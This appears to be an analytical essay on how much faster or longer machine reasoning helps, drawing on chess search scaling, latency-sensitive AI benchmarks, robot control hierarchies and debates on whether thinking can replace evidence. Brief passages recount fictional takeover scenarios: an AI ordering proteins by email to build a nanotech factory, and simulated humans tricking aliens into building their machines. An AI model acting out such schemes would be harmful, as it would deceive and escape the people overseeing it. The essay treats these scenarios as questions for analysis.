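Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to expose weaknesses, and the same models stayed highly accurate on standard arithmetic tests however long they reasoned. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes how to make a model think longer by blocking the marker that ends its reasoning and inserting the word "Wait". This improves scores up to a point. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that models pushed too far become unstable and start to repeat themselves. It also cites Zeng and colleagues (2025),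 who found that correct solutions are shorter on average than incorrect ones, and that models lengthen their reasoning mostly by revising what they have already written.

Better training can remove at least some of the harm. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) studied models that answer questions about sound. An untrained model's accuracy fell sharply as its reasoning grew longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning as well as correct answers, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. A version that also penalised overthinking reached 77.1% with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. Results from such short chains are weak evidence about models that write tens of thousands of tokens, but they show that longer reasoning doesn't have to reduce accuracy. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that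 extra computation helps when it produces different, relevant lines of reasoning and the system has a reliable way to judge them, and that length itself isn't the cause of the improvement.

### Search time in chess

Chess offers a much longer record, because people have run chess programs on faster and faster machines for decades and measured them all on one scale. A player rated d Elo points above an opponent can expect a share

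1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the points, where a draw counts as half. A lead of 70 gives 60%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, by the forum writer hippke, describes an experiment with Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs of its time. The program played a copy of itself with half as much search, then that copy played another with the search halved again, and so on for twelve halvings.

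| Positions searched per move | Elo gained from 16 times as much search | Average per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,000 | 899 | 225 |
| 68,000 to 1.1 million | 403 | 101 |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 97 | 24 |

A sixteenfold speedup added about 900 points to a very slow machine and fewer than 100 to a fast one. That speedup is slightly larger than the speed gap between the two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol.

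It is less certain how quickly the gains fade. The figures for the fast end come from matches that were probably too short to measure such small differences, since the first had only 100 games. *Useful data*, a collection of measurements from the Stockfish project, reports that eight times as much thinking time was worth 218 points, or 73 per doubling, in games of about a minute per side. hippke's figures give only 62 points for all three doublings over what should be a similar range. More recently, in the forum thread *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass put the gain for today's top programs at almost nothing. He suggested that it might be larger if chess had no draws. Two programs that never lose will draw every game, even if one evaluates positions much better.

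The Stockfish project also compared serial and parallel search. In the same one-minute games, running eight threads at once for the normal time gained 179 points, 82% of what one thread gained from eight times as long. In ten-second games, eight threads with the normal time were 66 points weaker than one thread with eight times as long. Parallel search is slightly worse per unit of computation, but it gives most of the benefit without the extra time. Chess suits parallel search because different threads can examine different moves.

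AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* notes that IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, under standard tournament time limits in 1997. Deep Blue used 30 processors and 480 special chess chips. In the discussion of *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil pointed out that programs on ordinary computers were rated only 2,400 to 2,500, while Kasparov was rated about 2,850. Erdil argued that a home computer could have played better than Deep Blue if given enough time.

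If each doubling of thinking time added 70 rating points, closing a 400-point gap would take 5.7 doublings, and a three-minute move would take over two and a half hours. An experiment suggests that closing the gap would have taken much longer. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke (2021) ran Rebel 6, a leading program of the mid-1990s, with about 200 times the computation it had on a PC of its day. Its rating rose from 2,415 to about 2,690, or 36 points per doubling, which still left it well short of Kasparov. At that rate, closing a 400-point gap would take more than four days per move.

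Another participant in the discussion objected that a home computer might run out of memory first, and that people gained more from extra time than programs did because people spent it on the most promising moves. The second objection applies to a match in which both sides get extra time, but Erdil was imagining one in which only the computer does.

### Better models instead of longer searches

Home computers did overtake the best players, but better programs did much of the work. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, the top machine on a Swedish rating list passed the top human in 2006. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would play at Kasparov's level on a desktop chip from 1994, three years before Deep Blue's victory. (The test did not reduce the memory to what a 1994 computer would have had.)

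Other tests measured how much extra search an old program needs to match a new one.

| Older program | Newer program | Extra search the older one needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | Stockfish 17 | 6 times in ten-second games, 16 times in one-minute games |
| Stockfish 3 | Stockfish 13 | about 32 times |
| Rebel 6 | Stockfish 13 | about 800 times |

Stockfish's developers say that upgrading from version 14 to 17 lets users analyse games at least six times faster at roughly the same quality. The figure of 16 is partly an extrapolation, since Stockfish 14 was still losing when given eight times as long. It suggests that the better program also makes better use of extra time, so an older one falls further behind as games get longer.

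Language models show a similar effect. *LLM Reasoning Modes (6/6)* (maju-tech, 2026) gives Anthropic's figures for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. At medium effort, Claude Opus 4.5 matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's best score with 76% fewer output tokens, which is roughly equivalent to making Sonnet four times faster. At high effort, it beat that score by 4.3 points with 48% fewer tokens. The time saved depends on how quickly each model produces tokens. If Opus ran at half Sonnet's speed, it would still match Sonnet's score in about half the time.

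OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that Astra uses fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance. Artificial Analysis found that at max effort, where Astra averages 27,000 tokens per task, it scores six points higher.

Using fewer tokens doesn't always mean a model is better, though. micjm's *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol reason much less than their predecessors did when competing against other models on real work. micjm noted the release's poor reception and suspected that OpenAI had tuned the models to save money.

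Making a model larger may not shorten its reasoning. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models of different sizes from one family on problems of increasing size. Accuracy fell exponentially as the problems grew, but it fell more slowly for larger models, so they could solve harder problems. When a small and a large model both solved a problem, they used about the same number of tokens. The larger model takes longer to produce each token, so the smaller one would usually finish these problems first.

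## Decisions with a deadline

A chess position or an exam question stays the same while a model thinks about it. A driver, a trader or a robot carrying dishes has to act in a situation that keeps changing, so an action that was right when the system started thinking can be wrong by the time it takes effect.

Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, turned this into a formal definition. At time t, an agent observes its environment and starts choosing an action, a. The action takes effect after a delay Δ, when the environment has changed from E(t) to E(t + Δ). The agent's total reward is

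r = Σ R(a, E(t + Δ))

where the sum covers all its decisions and R is the value of an action in the environment that it meets. For an ordinary question, the value depends only on what the agent knew when it began, so Δ has no effect. Kang and colleagues call tasks in which Δ does matter *latency-sensitive*.

For a language model, the delay Δ is roughly nτ, the number of tokens times the time per token. Longer reasoning or a larger model therefore has to improve the action enough to make up for the extra delay.

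*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Snake, a game in which the player steers a growing snake around obstacles. A model chose to turn left, which was safe on the board it saw. But it took 824 milliseconds to answer, and the snake moved every 667 milliseconds. By the time the turn took effect, the snake had moved down a square, and turning left from there killed it.

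### Trading and Street Fighter

Kang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights on two tasks. One was a trading simulation based on second-by-second prices of Nvidia and Amazon shares on August 5, 2024, a day when stock markets fell sharply around the world. Whenever the gap between buying and selling prices exceeded 2%, the models had to decide whether to trade, and the simulated exchange gave faster models better prices. In the other task, the models played the fighting game Street Fighter against one another.

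The researchers varied speed through the size of the model and the number of bits it used for each number. Using eight bits instead of 16 makes a model up to twice as fast with almost no loss of quality. Using four makes it up to four times as fast but often ruins its answers. Their method, FPX, mixes four and eight bits within one model. For each layer that multiplies matrices, it compares the output at 16 bits, A₁₆, with the output at four bits, A₄:

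ε = ‖A₁₆ − A₄‖ / ‖A₁₆‖

The bars denote the overall size of a list of numbers, so ε is the relative error. FPX uses four bits in the layers with the smallest errors and eight bits in the rest. The researchers varied the share of four-bit layers in steps of 10% and kept the best setting for each model and task.

| Task | Weights | Average bits | Response time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | 14 billion | 7.2 | 713 ms | +26.5% in a day |
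| Trading | 14 billion | 16 | 1,302 ms | +17.2% |
| Trading | 7 billion | 16 | 619 ms | −3.3% |
| Trading | 7 billion | 8 | 394 ms | −12.9% |
| Street Fighter | 3 billion | 6.8 | 195 ms | rating 5.99 |
| Street Fighter | 7 billion | 7.2 | 354 ms | rating 2.33 |
| Street Fighter | 1.5 billion | 8 | 142 ms | rating −1.25 |

In trading, the largest model made good decisions. It made money even at its slowest, and speed helped it. The seven-billion-weight model lost money at every speed in the results, and lost more when it was faster. Kang and colleagues suggest that quicker responses can make a model lose money at a higher rate. The evidence for that is thin, because the lower precision that made the smaller model faster may also have made its decisions worse.

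In Street Fighter, the three-billion-weight model beat the slower model with seven billion weights. The game needs little strategy, so a decent move in time is worth more than a better one that arrives late. But the smallest and fastest model did worse than both, because its moves were too poor. (The ratings use a different scale from chess ratings.)

Too much compression made both models perform worse. The trading model's return fell to 12.9% with four bits in 40% of its layers, and to zero with 60%. In Street Fighter, the three-billion-weight model won 80% of its matches against its own 16-bit version with four bits in 30% of its layers, and 72.5% with none. If each figure comes from 40 matches, that is 32 wins against 29, which could easily be chance. With four bits in 60% of its layers, it won only five matches. The experiment does not locate the best setting precisely.

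### Slowing the clock

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) changes the speed of the environment rather than the speed of the model. Its Real-Time Reasoning Gym contains three games. In Freeway, the player crosses several lanes of traffic. In Snake, apples appear and soon vanish. In Overcooked, the player makes soup with a scripted partner. Each game advances one step after a fixed number of tokens, whether or not the agent has chosen an action. An agent that hasn't chosen keeps moving in the same direction or, in Overcooked, stands still.

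The researchers compared a reactive agent with a planning agent. The reactive agent used DeepSeek V3, which answers without long reasoning, to choose one action at every step. The planning agent used DeepSeek R1, which could reason for several steps before it produced a sequence of actions. V3 and R1 are the same size, so the comparison tests the effect of longer reasoning rather than of model size.

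A third agent, AgileThinker, combined the two. R1 reasoned continuously in the background. Near the end of each step, V3 chose an action based on the latest state of the game and R1's unfinished reasoning. The table gives average scores across the three games at medium difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tokens per game step | Reactive | Planning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
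| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The planning agent scored more than twice as much as the reactive one with 32,000 tokens per step, but less than a third as much with 8,000, because its plans were then for positions that no longer existed. The change was even sharper in Snake, where the planning agent's score fell from 0.96 to 0.03 while the reactive agent's stayed at 0.48.

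Wen and colleagues repeated the test with a real clock, on a service that took about 0.047 seconds per token, and gave each step six minutes, enough for roughly 8,000 tokens. The planning agent again did very badly. Hardware four times as fast could produce about 32,000 tokens in the same time. Going by the table, that would raise the planning agent's score from 0.11 to 0.92 and leave the reactive agent's at 0.39. But six minutes is a very long time for one move in a video game, and a game of 100 steps would last ten hours.

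Cutting R1's reasoning short did not make up for its lack of speed. When the researchers stopped it at 4,000 tokens and made it act, its average score was 0.01, because the interrupted reasoning usually contained no usable action.

AgileThinker did better because V3 could use R1's reasoning before R1 had finished. In one game of Snake, the nearest apple led into a trap. The reactive agent moved towards it and crashed three steps later. R1 on its own detected the trap, but its snake hit a wall while R1 was still processing an old position. In the combined agent, V3 used R1's warning to steer towards a safer apple.

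In Snake, the combined agent lost to the planning agent at the slowest clock speed, by 0.83 to 0.96, and to the reactive agent at the fastest, by 0.42 to 0.48. It also ran two models at once, but even when they had to share a limited throughput, it beat either agent alone in all three games at 8,000 tokens per step. Its advantage was largest in hard games. At that clock speed, it and the reactive agent both averaged almost 0.9 on easy games, but on hard ones the combined agent scored 0.50 and the reactive agent 0.15.

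### Rankings that reverse

Pan and colleagues made the same kind of comparison between newer models that differ much more from each other. Their benchmark has 180 tasks from six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, took about 19 seconds per response. Jev, a "decision model" that scores a list of possible actions instead of writing text, took about half a second. Both played the same test tasks at several clock speeds. A score of 100 meant reaching a fixed target in the game.

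| Game clock | GPT-6.1-sol | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Paused while the model thinks | 43.9 | 28.3 |
| Live | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| 1.5 times faster | 1.5 | 10.9 |
| Twice as fast | 1.5 | 6.6 |

GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of the six games when the games paused, but on the live clock Jev's average score was nine times as high. Making the games faster barely affected GPT-6.1-sol's score, which was already so low that it could hardly fall further.

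The same reversal occurs in office-style tasks. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, tested models as assistants on a simulated phone. One timed task was to message several colleagues about a cab and order one if nobody replied within three minutes. The simulated clock kept running while the model generated its answer. GPT-5, at three levels of reasoning effort, completed these percentages of tasks:

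| Reasoning effort | Tasks with many actions | Timed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9 | 5.2 |
| Low | 52.7 | 2.3 |
| High | 69.2 | 0.0 |

More reasoning improved results on the untimed work but worsened them on the timed tasks. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting generation time, GPT-5 at high effort completed 34.4% of the timed tasks and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 26.7%. When they counted it, Claude completed 8.1% and GPT-5 completed none. A test that pauses while a model generates its response therefore doesn't measure capability under a deadline, and it can rank two systems differently from a test that counts that time on the same tasks.

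Models from 2026 have the same difficulty. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a separate set of 50 game and web tasks. Claude Opus 5 at high effort completed 70% of the tasks when the clock paused and 14% when it ran. At low effort, Kimi K3 completed more tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol on the paused clock (60% to 42%) but fewer on the live one (13% to 18%). The five-point difference on the live clock is small for 50 tasks, even over three runs.

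GPT-6 Astra had the best live results, completing 42 to 44% of tasks at high effort while taking about four seconds per decision. Jev, the fastest model, took half a second per decision and completed about 12% of all tasks. It attempted only the 30 web tasks and completed about 20% of those, compared with 52% for Astra.

Tang and colleagues also tested 27 people, who completed 72% of the game tasks, more than twice the best model's share, and acted every 0.87 seconds on average. They completed only 7% of the web tasks, perhaps because they took too long to understand the unfamiliar rules.

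Slowness caused only some of the models' failures. An AI judge attributed 19% of failures to thinking for too long, 13% to acting or waiting at the wrong moment and 9% to missing a change. In the board game Gomoku, for example, Gemini 3.8 Flash had ten seconds for its first move but spent 12.5 seconds and 1,501 tokens rechecking coordinates. It could have moved in time on hardware about 25% faster or by stopping 300 tokens earlier, but it did not adjust its reasoning to the deadline.

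### Thinking before the game starts

A slow model can help a fast one if it does its thinking beforehand. Pan and colleagues' TORSI method uses GPT-6.1-sol to coach Jev between games. Jev first plays ten practice tasks of each type. GPT-6.1-sol studies the recordings, returns to saved positions and tests other actions with the game paused or slowed. It then writes short instructions, which Jev tries at live speed. The researchers adopt the instructions only if they improve Jev's score on ten separate validation tasks, and test the result on ten more.

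One instruction for Mario was to release the jump button before jumping again. Another, for Snake, was to keep an escape route open instead of chasing food into a dead end. Jev doesn't have to work out such rules during the game, so the slow model's reasoning adds very little to Δ.

After two rounds, Jev's average live score rose from 13.5 to 24.2, with gains in all six games, for about $24 in model fees. This closed roughly a third of the gap between Jev's original live score and GPT-6.1-sol's paused score. Practice seems to have been essential. After one round, Jev scored 13.1 with instructions based only on recordings and 19.4 with instructions based on practice by both models, but the researchers did not give each version the same amount of practice.

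The instructions also helped other models. The average score of StartLux 4B, a small decision model, rose from 12.2 to 25.1, although about four-fifths of the gain came from one game. All these tests used the same six types of game. The method needs an environment that the slow model can save and replay, so it would be much harder to use where mistakes are irreversible.

Wen and colleagues tried a related approach in which R1 wrote a program to play the game. At 16,000 tokens per step, the program scored 0.96 in Freeway, where a simple search can check every possible route, but only 0.23 in Snake. Slow thinking is easiest to do in advance when a few rules cover most of what can happen.

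### Fast control and slow planning in robots

Robots need to divide work between slow and fast models because balance requires corrections every few milliseconds. *Helix*, a 2025 announcement from the humanoid robot company Figure AI, describes a tradeoff between models that understand images and language, which are general but slow, and models that control movement, which are fast but narrow.

Figure AI's *Introducing Helix 02*, from 2026, describes a robot with three levels of control. System 2 interprets the scene and sets goals such as walking to the dishwasher. System 1 uses cameras and touch sensors to choose target positions for the joints 200 times a second. System 0, a network of only ten million weights, handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second, which gives it one millisecond for a complete correction. GPT-5.6 Sol takes 1.3 milliseconds to produce a single token on its fast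 hardware, which is longer than System 0's limit.

In the company's demonstration, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes without human help. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the company gave no error rate or number of attempts, so the video is evidence that the design can work but doesn't show how often it does.

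Many other robots have a similar structure. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists examples from NVIDIA, Google and others. According to *UniFS* (2026), the slow part typically runs one to five times a second and the fast part 20 to 50 times. The fast part acts on outdated information if the difference between these rates is too large, and the division saves little time if it is too small.

Faster planning can still help. In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026), cutting the planning delay from 1,094 to 125 milliseconds raised the share of time that a robot's arms were moving from 29% to 66%. Planning became almost nine times faster, but the share of time spent moving rose only 2.3-fold. Even instant planning could have raised it at most 3.4-fold, to 100%.

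### When more speed stops helping

If the environment does not change during the delay, E(t + Δ) is the same as E(t), and shortening the delay does not increase the reward. Speed has a similar limit in Street Fighter, where each action takes about 200 milliseconds to complete, so a player can carry out only about five decisions a second. The best model responded in 195 milliseconds, which was already fast enough, so the smallest model gained no advantage by responding in 142 milliseconds.

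Faster hardware could still help by making a better model fast enough to use. The seven-billion-weight model took 354 milliseconds per move, so hardware twice as fast would bring it below 200. It might then beat the three-billion-weight model, which would gain nothing from the same upgrade. Similarly, in Wen and colleagues' games, the planning agent could take advantage of a slower clock but the reactive agent could not.

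Pausing the clock while a model thinks gives a good estimate of the most that speed alone could achieve. With the clock paused, Claude Opus 5 still failed 30% of Tang and colleagues' tasks. It also saw only one screenshot per second, and faster processing would not reveal events that happened between screenshots.

The limit is harder to find when the environment contains rivals, because the speed worth having then depends on how fast they are. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* notes that a trader who is faster by a nanosecond may win most of the trades. A robotic hand with a high-speed camera can win every round of rock-paper-scissors without any strategy, by seeing its opponent's move and countering it.

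## Whether reasoning can replace evidence

The robotic hand that wins every round of rock-paper-scissors depends on its camera as much as on its speed. Without the camera, it would win about a third of its rounds against a random player, however fast its processor. Scientists who lack observations are in a similar position, and people disagree about how far better or faster reasoning could make up for missing observations.

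### Kelly's argument against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued that reasoning can't replace evidence in *Thinkism*, a well-known 2008 post on his blog, The Technium. He used the word "thinkism" for the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was answering a scenario in which an AI learns to design proteins within hours, orders some from laboratories by email, and two days later has the parts for a nanotechnology factory. Kelly expected machines to become smarter than people and to speed up science, but he thought little would happen the day after the first such machine appeared.

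Kelly's main premise is that the data for many discoveries don't exist yet. He argued that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading every scientific paper and thinking about it. *Think Twice* (2013), a point-by-point reply, argues that the amount of data a conclusion requires depends on who is drawing it. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but as far as anyone knows, nobody flew in one until 1783. The reply adds that a treatment for ageing might not require a full account of how cells age, if doctors could repair the damage faster than it builds up. On both points, a discovery needs less evidence than Kelly assumed, but it still needs some, such as tests of whether the repairs work in a living body.

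Kelly's example from physics was the collider, which smashes particles together and records what comes out. Without one, he wrote, even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles. *Think Twice* cites Einstein, who developed special relativity while working in a patent office. Einstein was explaining observations that other people had already made, so the example shows how much one person can learn from existing evidence. Kelly's wording is too strong, though, because physicists can often predict what a collider should find. Peter Higgs and others proposed a new particle in 1964 by reasoning from known physics. Rival theories did not include it, and the question stayed open until CERN's collider produced the particle in 2012.

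Kelly also argued that experiments on living things take days, months or years, because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lists slow experiments and missing data as separate limits on what AI can achieve. Better reasoning could reduce the number of experiments needed, even where it can't shorten them. *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might need ten experiments where a lesser one needs a thousand.

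Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 equally plausible explanations is right. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 experiments on average. If every experiment rules out half of the remaining explanations, ten are enough, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. No reasoner could reliably finish in fewer than ten yes-or-no experiments. Ten is optimistic, because it requires clean results and, at every stage, a feasible experiment that splits the remaining explanations evenly.

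### When the data fit two theories equally well

Kelly's premise about missing data has an exact counterpart in probability theory. Bayes' rule describes how an ideal reasoner changes its beliefs when it sees new data. For two theories, A and B, and data D, the rule is

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)]

P(A) is the prior, the probability of A before the data arrive, and P(A | D) is its probability afterwards. P(D | A) is the probability of the data if A is true. If the data are equally probable under both theories, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change.

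Suppose a reasoner has seen only a video of a falling apple. Under theory A, all masses attract one another. Under theory B, the ground pulls on everything, and apples don't attract each other at all. The reasoner starts out thinking that B is four times as likely as A, so A has a probability of 20%. If each theory gives the apple's fall a probability of 0.9, the new odds are

1/4 × 0.9/0.9 = 1/4

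and A is still at 20%. A thousand more videos of the same kind would each multiply the odds by 1. A faster reasoner would finish the calculation sooner and get the same answer.

In 1798 the physicist Henry Cavendish did an experiment that can distinguish between the two theories. He hung small weights from a delicate balance and measured how far large lead balls pulled them sideways. Suppose a result like his has a probability of 95% if A is true and 1% if B is true, where the 1% allows for a fault in the apparatus. The odds on A become 1/4 × 95, or about 24 to 1, which is a probability of 96%.

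Bayes' rule assumes that the reasoner already knows what every theory predicts. Real reasoners don't, so thinking can sometimes replace new evidence. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit rotates about a hundredth of a degree per century faster than Newton's laws predict. In 1915 Einstein calculated that general relativity, his theory of gravity as curved space and time, accounts for the difference. The observation was more than fifty years old, but nobody could have known that it favoured general relativity before the theory existed. A better reasoner could presumably find more cases like this in existing records, but only where someone had already made the necessary observations.

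### "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message* is about how much evidence people leave unused. It takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one per second, each by a factor of exactly 256. Each change encodes one bit, depending on whether the star brightens or dims. The changes stop after about a month and a half, when 4,194,304 bits have arrived. The bits form a grid, which many physicists take to be a picture of objects in five-dimensional space.

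A second grid arrives ten years later and a third ten years after that. By then, physicists have worked out much of how the objects move. The grids turn out to be frames of a video from another universe, whose inhabitants are not very intelligent and seem to be running ours as a simulation. Over a very long time, the humans learn about the aliens' psychology and talk their way onto the aliens' internet. They then trick an alien into mixing the proteins that will build the humans' machines.

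Yudkowsky concluded that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He accepted that a reasoner can't expect one extra bit to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. The same limit applies to yes-or-no experiments. But he thought the limit was so far above human performance that people shouldn't find it reassuring.

*Think Twice* gives an example of how little data a judgment can need. In one study, half of the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of six by seven pixels, which contains about 168 bits. But they already knew what Napoleon looked like, and picking one face out of a thousand familiar ones takes only ten bits. Most of the information they used was in their memories from earlier observation.

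The story also illustrates the limit that Bayes' rule sets on reasoning without new evidence. After ten years of work on the first grid, the best minds on Earth still cannot rule out either of two theories. One is the five-dimensional space, and the other is that the grid encodes a cellular automaton like Rule 110. The first 128 bits of the second grid, which arrive in about two minutes, are enough to decide between them.

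The humans run about 60 billion times faster than the aliens, since half a billion years pass on Earth during three days for the aliens. But the humans don't win by reasoning alone, because they also read the aliens' physics papers and so benefit from experiments the aliens have done.

### General relativity from three frames

One passage in the story has caused a long argument. Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would invent general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. He added that it would be considering the theory, though "perhaps not [as] the dominant hypothesis" compared with Newton's. At least three frames are needed to reveal acceleration, since two give only a single speed.

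titotal, a computational physicist, examined the claim in April 2023 in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*. The post interprets Yudkowsky as saying that three frames would put Newton's law of gravity near the top of the list, and that a frame of an apple and a frame of grass would make general relativity fairly likely. That is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote, which requires only that general relativity be on the list.

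The post first argues that a webcam can't detect the gravitational attraction between apples. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of about 2.7 trillionths of a newton. In ten seconds, each would move about a nanometre, roughly ten times the width of an atom. (titotal gives a distance ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. To explain the fall by attraction, the reasoner would also have to assume that something about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple lies out of view. A simpler explanation is that the ground pulls on everything, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

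General relativity would be even harder to deduce. The evidence that distinguished it from Newton's theory came from Mercury's orbit and from an eclipse, when astronomers measured starlight bending by less than a thousandth of a degree as it passed close to the Sun. titotal then revealed that both pictures in the post came from computer graphics software that contains neither theory of gravity, so anyone who deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about how they were made.

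Commenters on *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* argued mostly about priors. General relativity and Newton's law predict almost the same motion for a falling apple. One commenter pointed out that a video of the fall gives no reason to prefer either theory, and that the post treated Newton's as the default without justification. A mind that knew curved geometry as well as people know flat geometry might find general relativity just as simple. The physicist answered that Newton's law takes fewer symbols and lines of code. The commenter thought this confused how short a theory is with how easy it is to compute.

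titotal and the commenter moved closer to agreement. titotal accepted that general relativity could count as simpler for someone who knew everything Einstein knew, including the laws of electricity and magnetism, but said that a mind that had seen only three frames would know none of that. The commenter declined to defend the three-frame claim.

Other commenters brought up AIXI, which scores highest on Legg and Hutter's measure and favours theories with short descriptions. One said that Yudkowsky thinks the laws of physics can be described in only about 500 bits. An uncompressed one-megapixel colour image contains 24 million bits, so a single frame would be more than enough to identify the laws if every bit halved the possibilities. But most of those bits have nothing to do with gravity. As titotal noted, a 400-megapixel camera reveals little more than a toy one if the lens cap is on, and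 frame 21 of a falling apple adds almost nothing to the first 20.

AIXI would also have to describe how its laws lead to this particular image, including the planet, apple and camera. One commenter guessed that this part would be much longer than the laws themselves. AIXI might then prefer the wrong laws if they allowed a shorter description of the image. Another commenter replied that the whole description could still fit into a few megabytes, though nobody calculated its length.

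Much of the disagreement disappears if forming a hypothesis, ranking it first and confirming it count as three separate achievements.

| Achievement | What it requires | General relativity |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the hypothesis | Mathematics and imagination | Possible in principle with almost no data |
| Ranking it first | Priors, and data that its rivals explain less well | Einstein had special relativity and Mercury's orbit |
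| Confirming it | New observations that its rivals get wrong | Astronomers measured starlight during an eclipse |

Taken literally, Yudkowsky's claim is only about forming the hypothesis, and it is plausible for a mind that can examine millions of theories. The counterarguments show that such a mind could not rank general relativity first from three frames, let alone confirm it. Having the theory on a list of millions would still help the mind decide where to look next. For example, it would know that Mercury's orbit was worth measuring carefully.

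### Chaos

Even a reasoner with the right theory may be unable to predict much if the system it studies is chaotic, meaning that small errors grow exponentially. Brisch and Kantz (2019), in *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems*, give the standard formula for how far ahead a forecast can reach. With slightly different symbols, it is

t = (1/λ) × ln(E/E₀)

Here E₀ is the error in the initial measurement, E is the error at which the forecast becomes useless, and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. An error grows by a factor of about 2.7 in each Lyapunov time, which is 1/λ. Making the initial measurement a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by ln(1,000), or about 6.9, Lyapunov times. *Mathematical modelling in Physics* (2025) concludes that improving accuracy "brings very little".

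*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) gives the example of a ball bouncing between three round bumpers. If the bumpers have a radius of two centimetres and are five centimetres apart, an error in the ball's position grows at least fivefold with every bounce. A camera that locates the ball to within a ten-thousandth of a millimetre allows a forecast of at most seven or eight bounces. A camera a thousand times more precise, accurate to the width of an atom, allows about 12. Quantum mechanics prevents much further improvement, because measuring the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain.

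For the weather, the standard formula may be too generous. Clouds change within minutes or hours while storm systems last for days, so small errors grow faster than large ones. Brisch and Kantz took data from an American weather model and found that the growth rate was roughly proportional to E^(−0.63), which becomes infinite as the error shrinks to nothing. The formula for the forecast's length in days then becomes

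t = (1 − E₀^0.63) / 0.063

where E₀ is a fraction of the largest possible error. If E₀ is a tenth, the forecast lasts 12.2 days. Measurements a thousand times better extend it to 15.8 days, and perfect ones would add only about another hour.

The two-week limit is still disputed. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to produce 732 forecasts for dates in 2020. They adjusted the starting conditions of each forecast until it matched the later weather as closely as possible. This reduced errors at ten days by 86% on average, and a smaller set of forecasts kept some skill beyond 30 days. But the adjustments relied on later observations, which forecasters don't have in advance. The adjustments also partly compensated for GraphCast's mistakes. The same starting conditions reduced errors by at most 21% in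 a different model, Pangu-Weather.

None of the quantities in these formulas depends on how fast the forecaster thinks. More computation does help with rounding, since computers store numbers to a limited precision and chaos amplifies the rounding errors. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (Angelidis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) examines a simple chaotic rule that turns x into 4x(1 − x). Errors double at each step on average, so every extra decimal digit extends the reliable part of the sequence by about 3.3 steps. The paper also shows how to prevent rounding errors from accumulating, by converting the rule into a similar one that a computer can follow with exact fractions. The sequence then stays reliable indefinitely, provided that the starting value is exact. Weather forecasts don't meet that condition, because their starting values have to be measured.

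AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* concludes that some important facts about the future are unknowable, however intelligent the forecaster. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that if unpredictability ruled out effective planning, people couldn't plan either. It adds that control can replace prediction. For example, a double pendulum, one rod hanging from another, swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. Heninger similarly observes that professional pinball players catch the ball on the flippers and aim for ramps to keep it away from the chaotic part of the table. A LessWrong commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* suggested asking an AI for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

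These replies are convincing about plans in general, but they don't help someone who needs the forecast itself, such as whether it will rain on a particular day next month.

### Simulation as a substitute for experiments

A reasoner with plenty of computing power could try to simulate the world and observe the simulation instead of the world itself. *Think Twice* predicts that this will make up for slow experiments. Once a model of a process has passed physical tests, a fast reasoner could run it millions of times faster than the real process and learn general rules from the results. Engineers already design bridges by calculation, which works because others have tested the laws of mechanics and measured the strength of steel.

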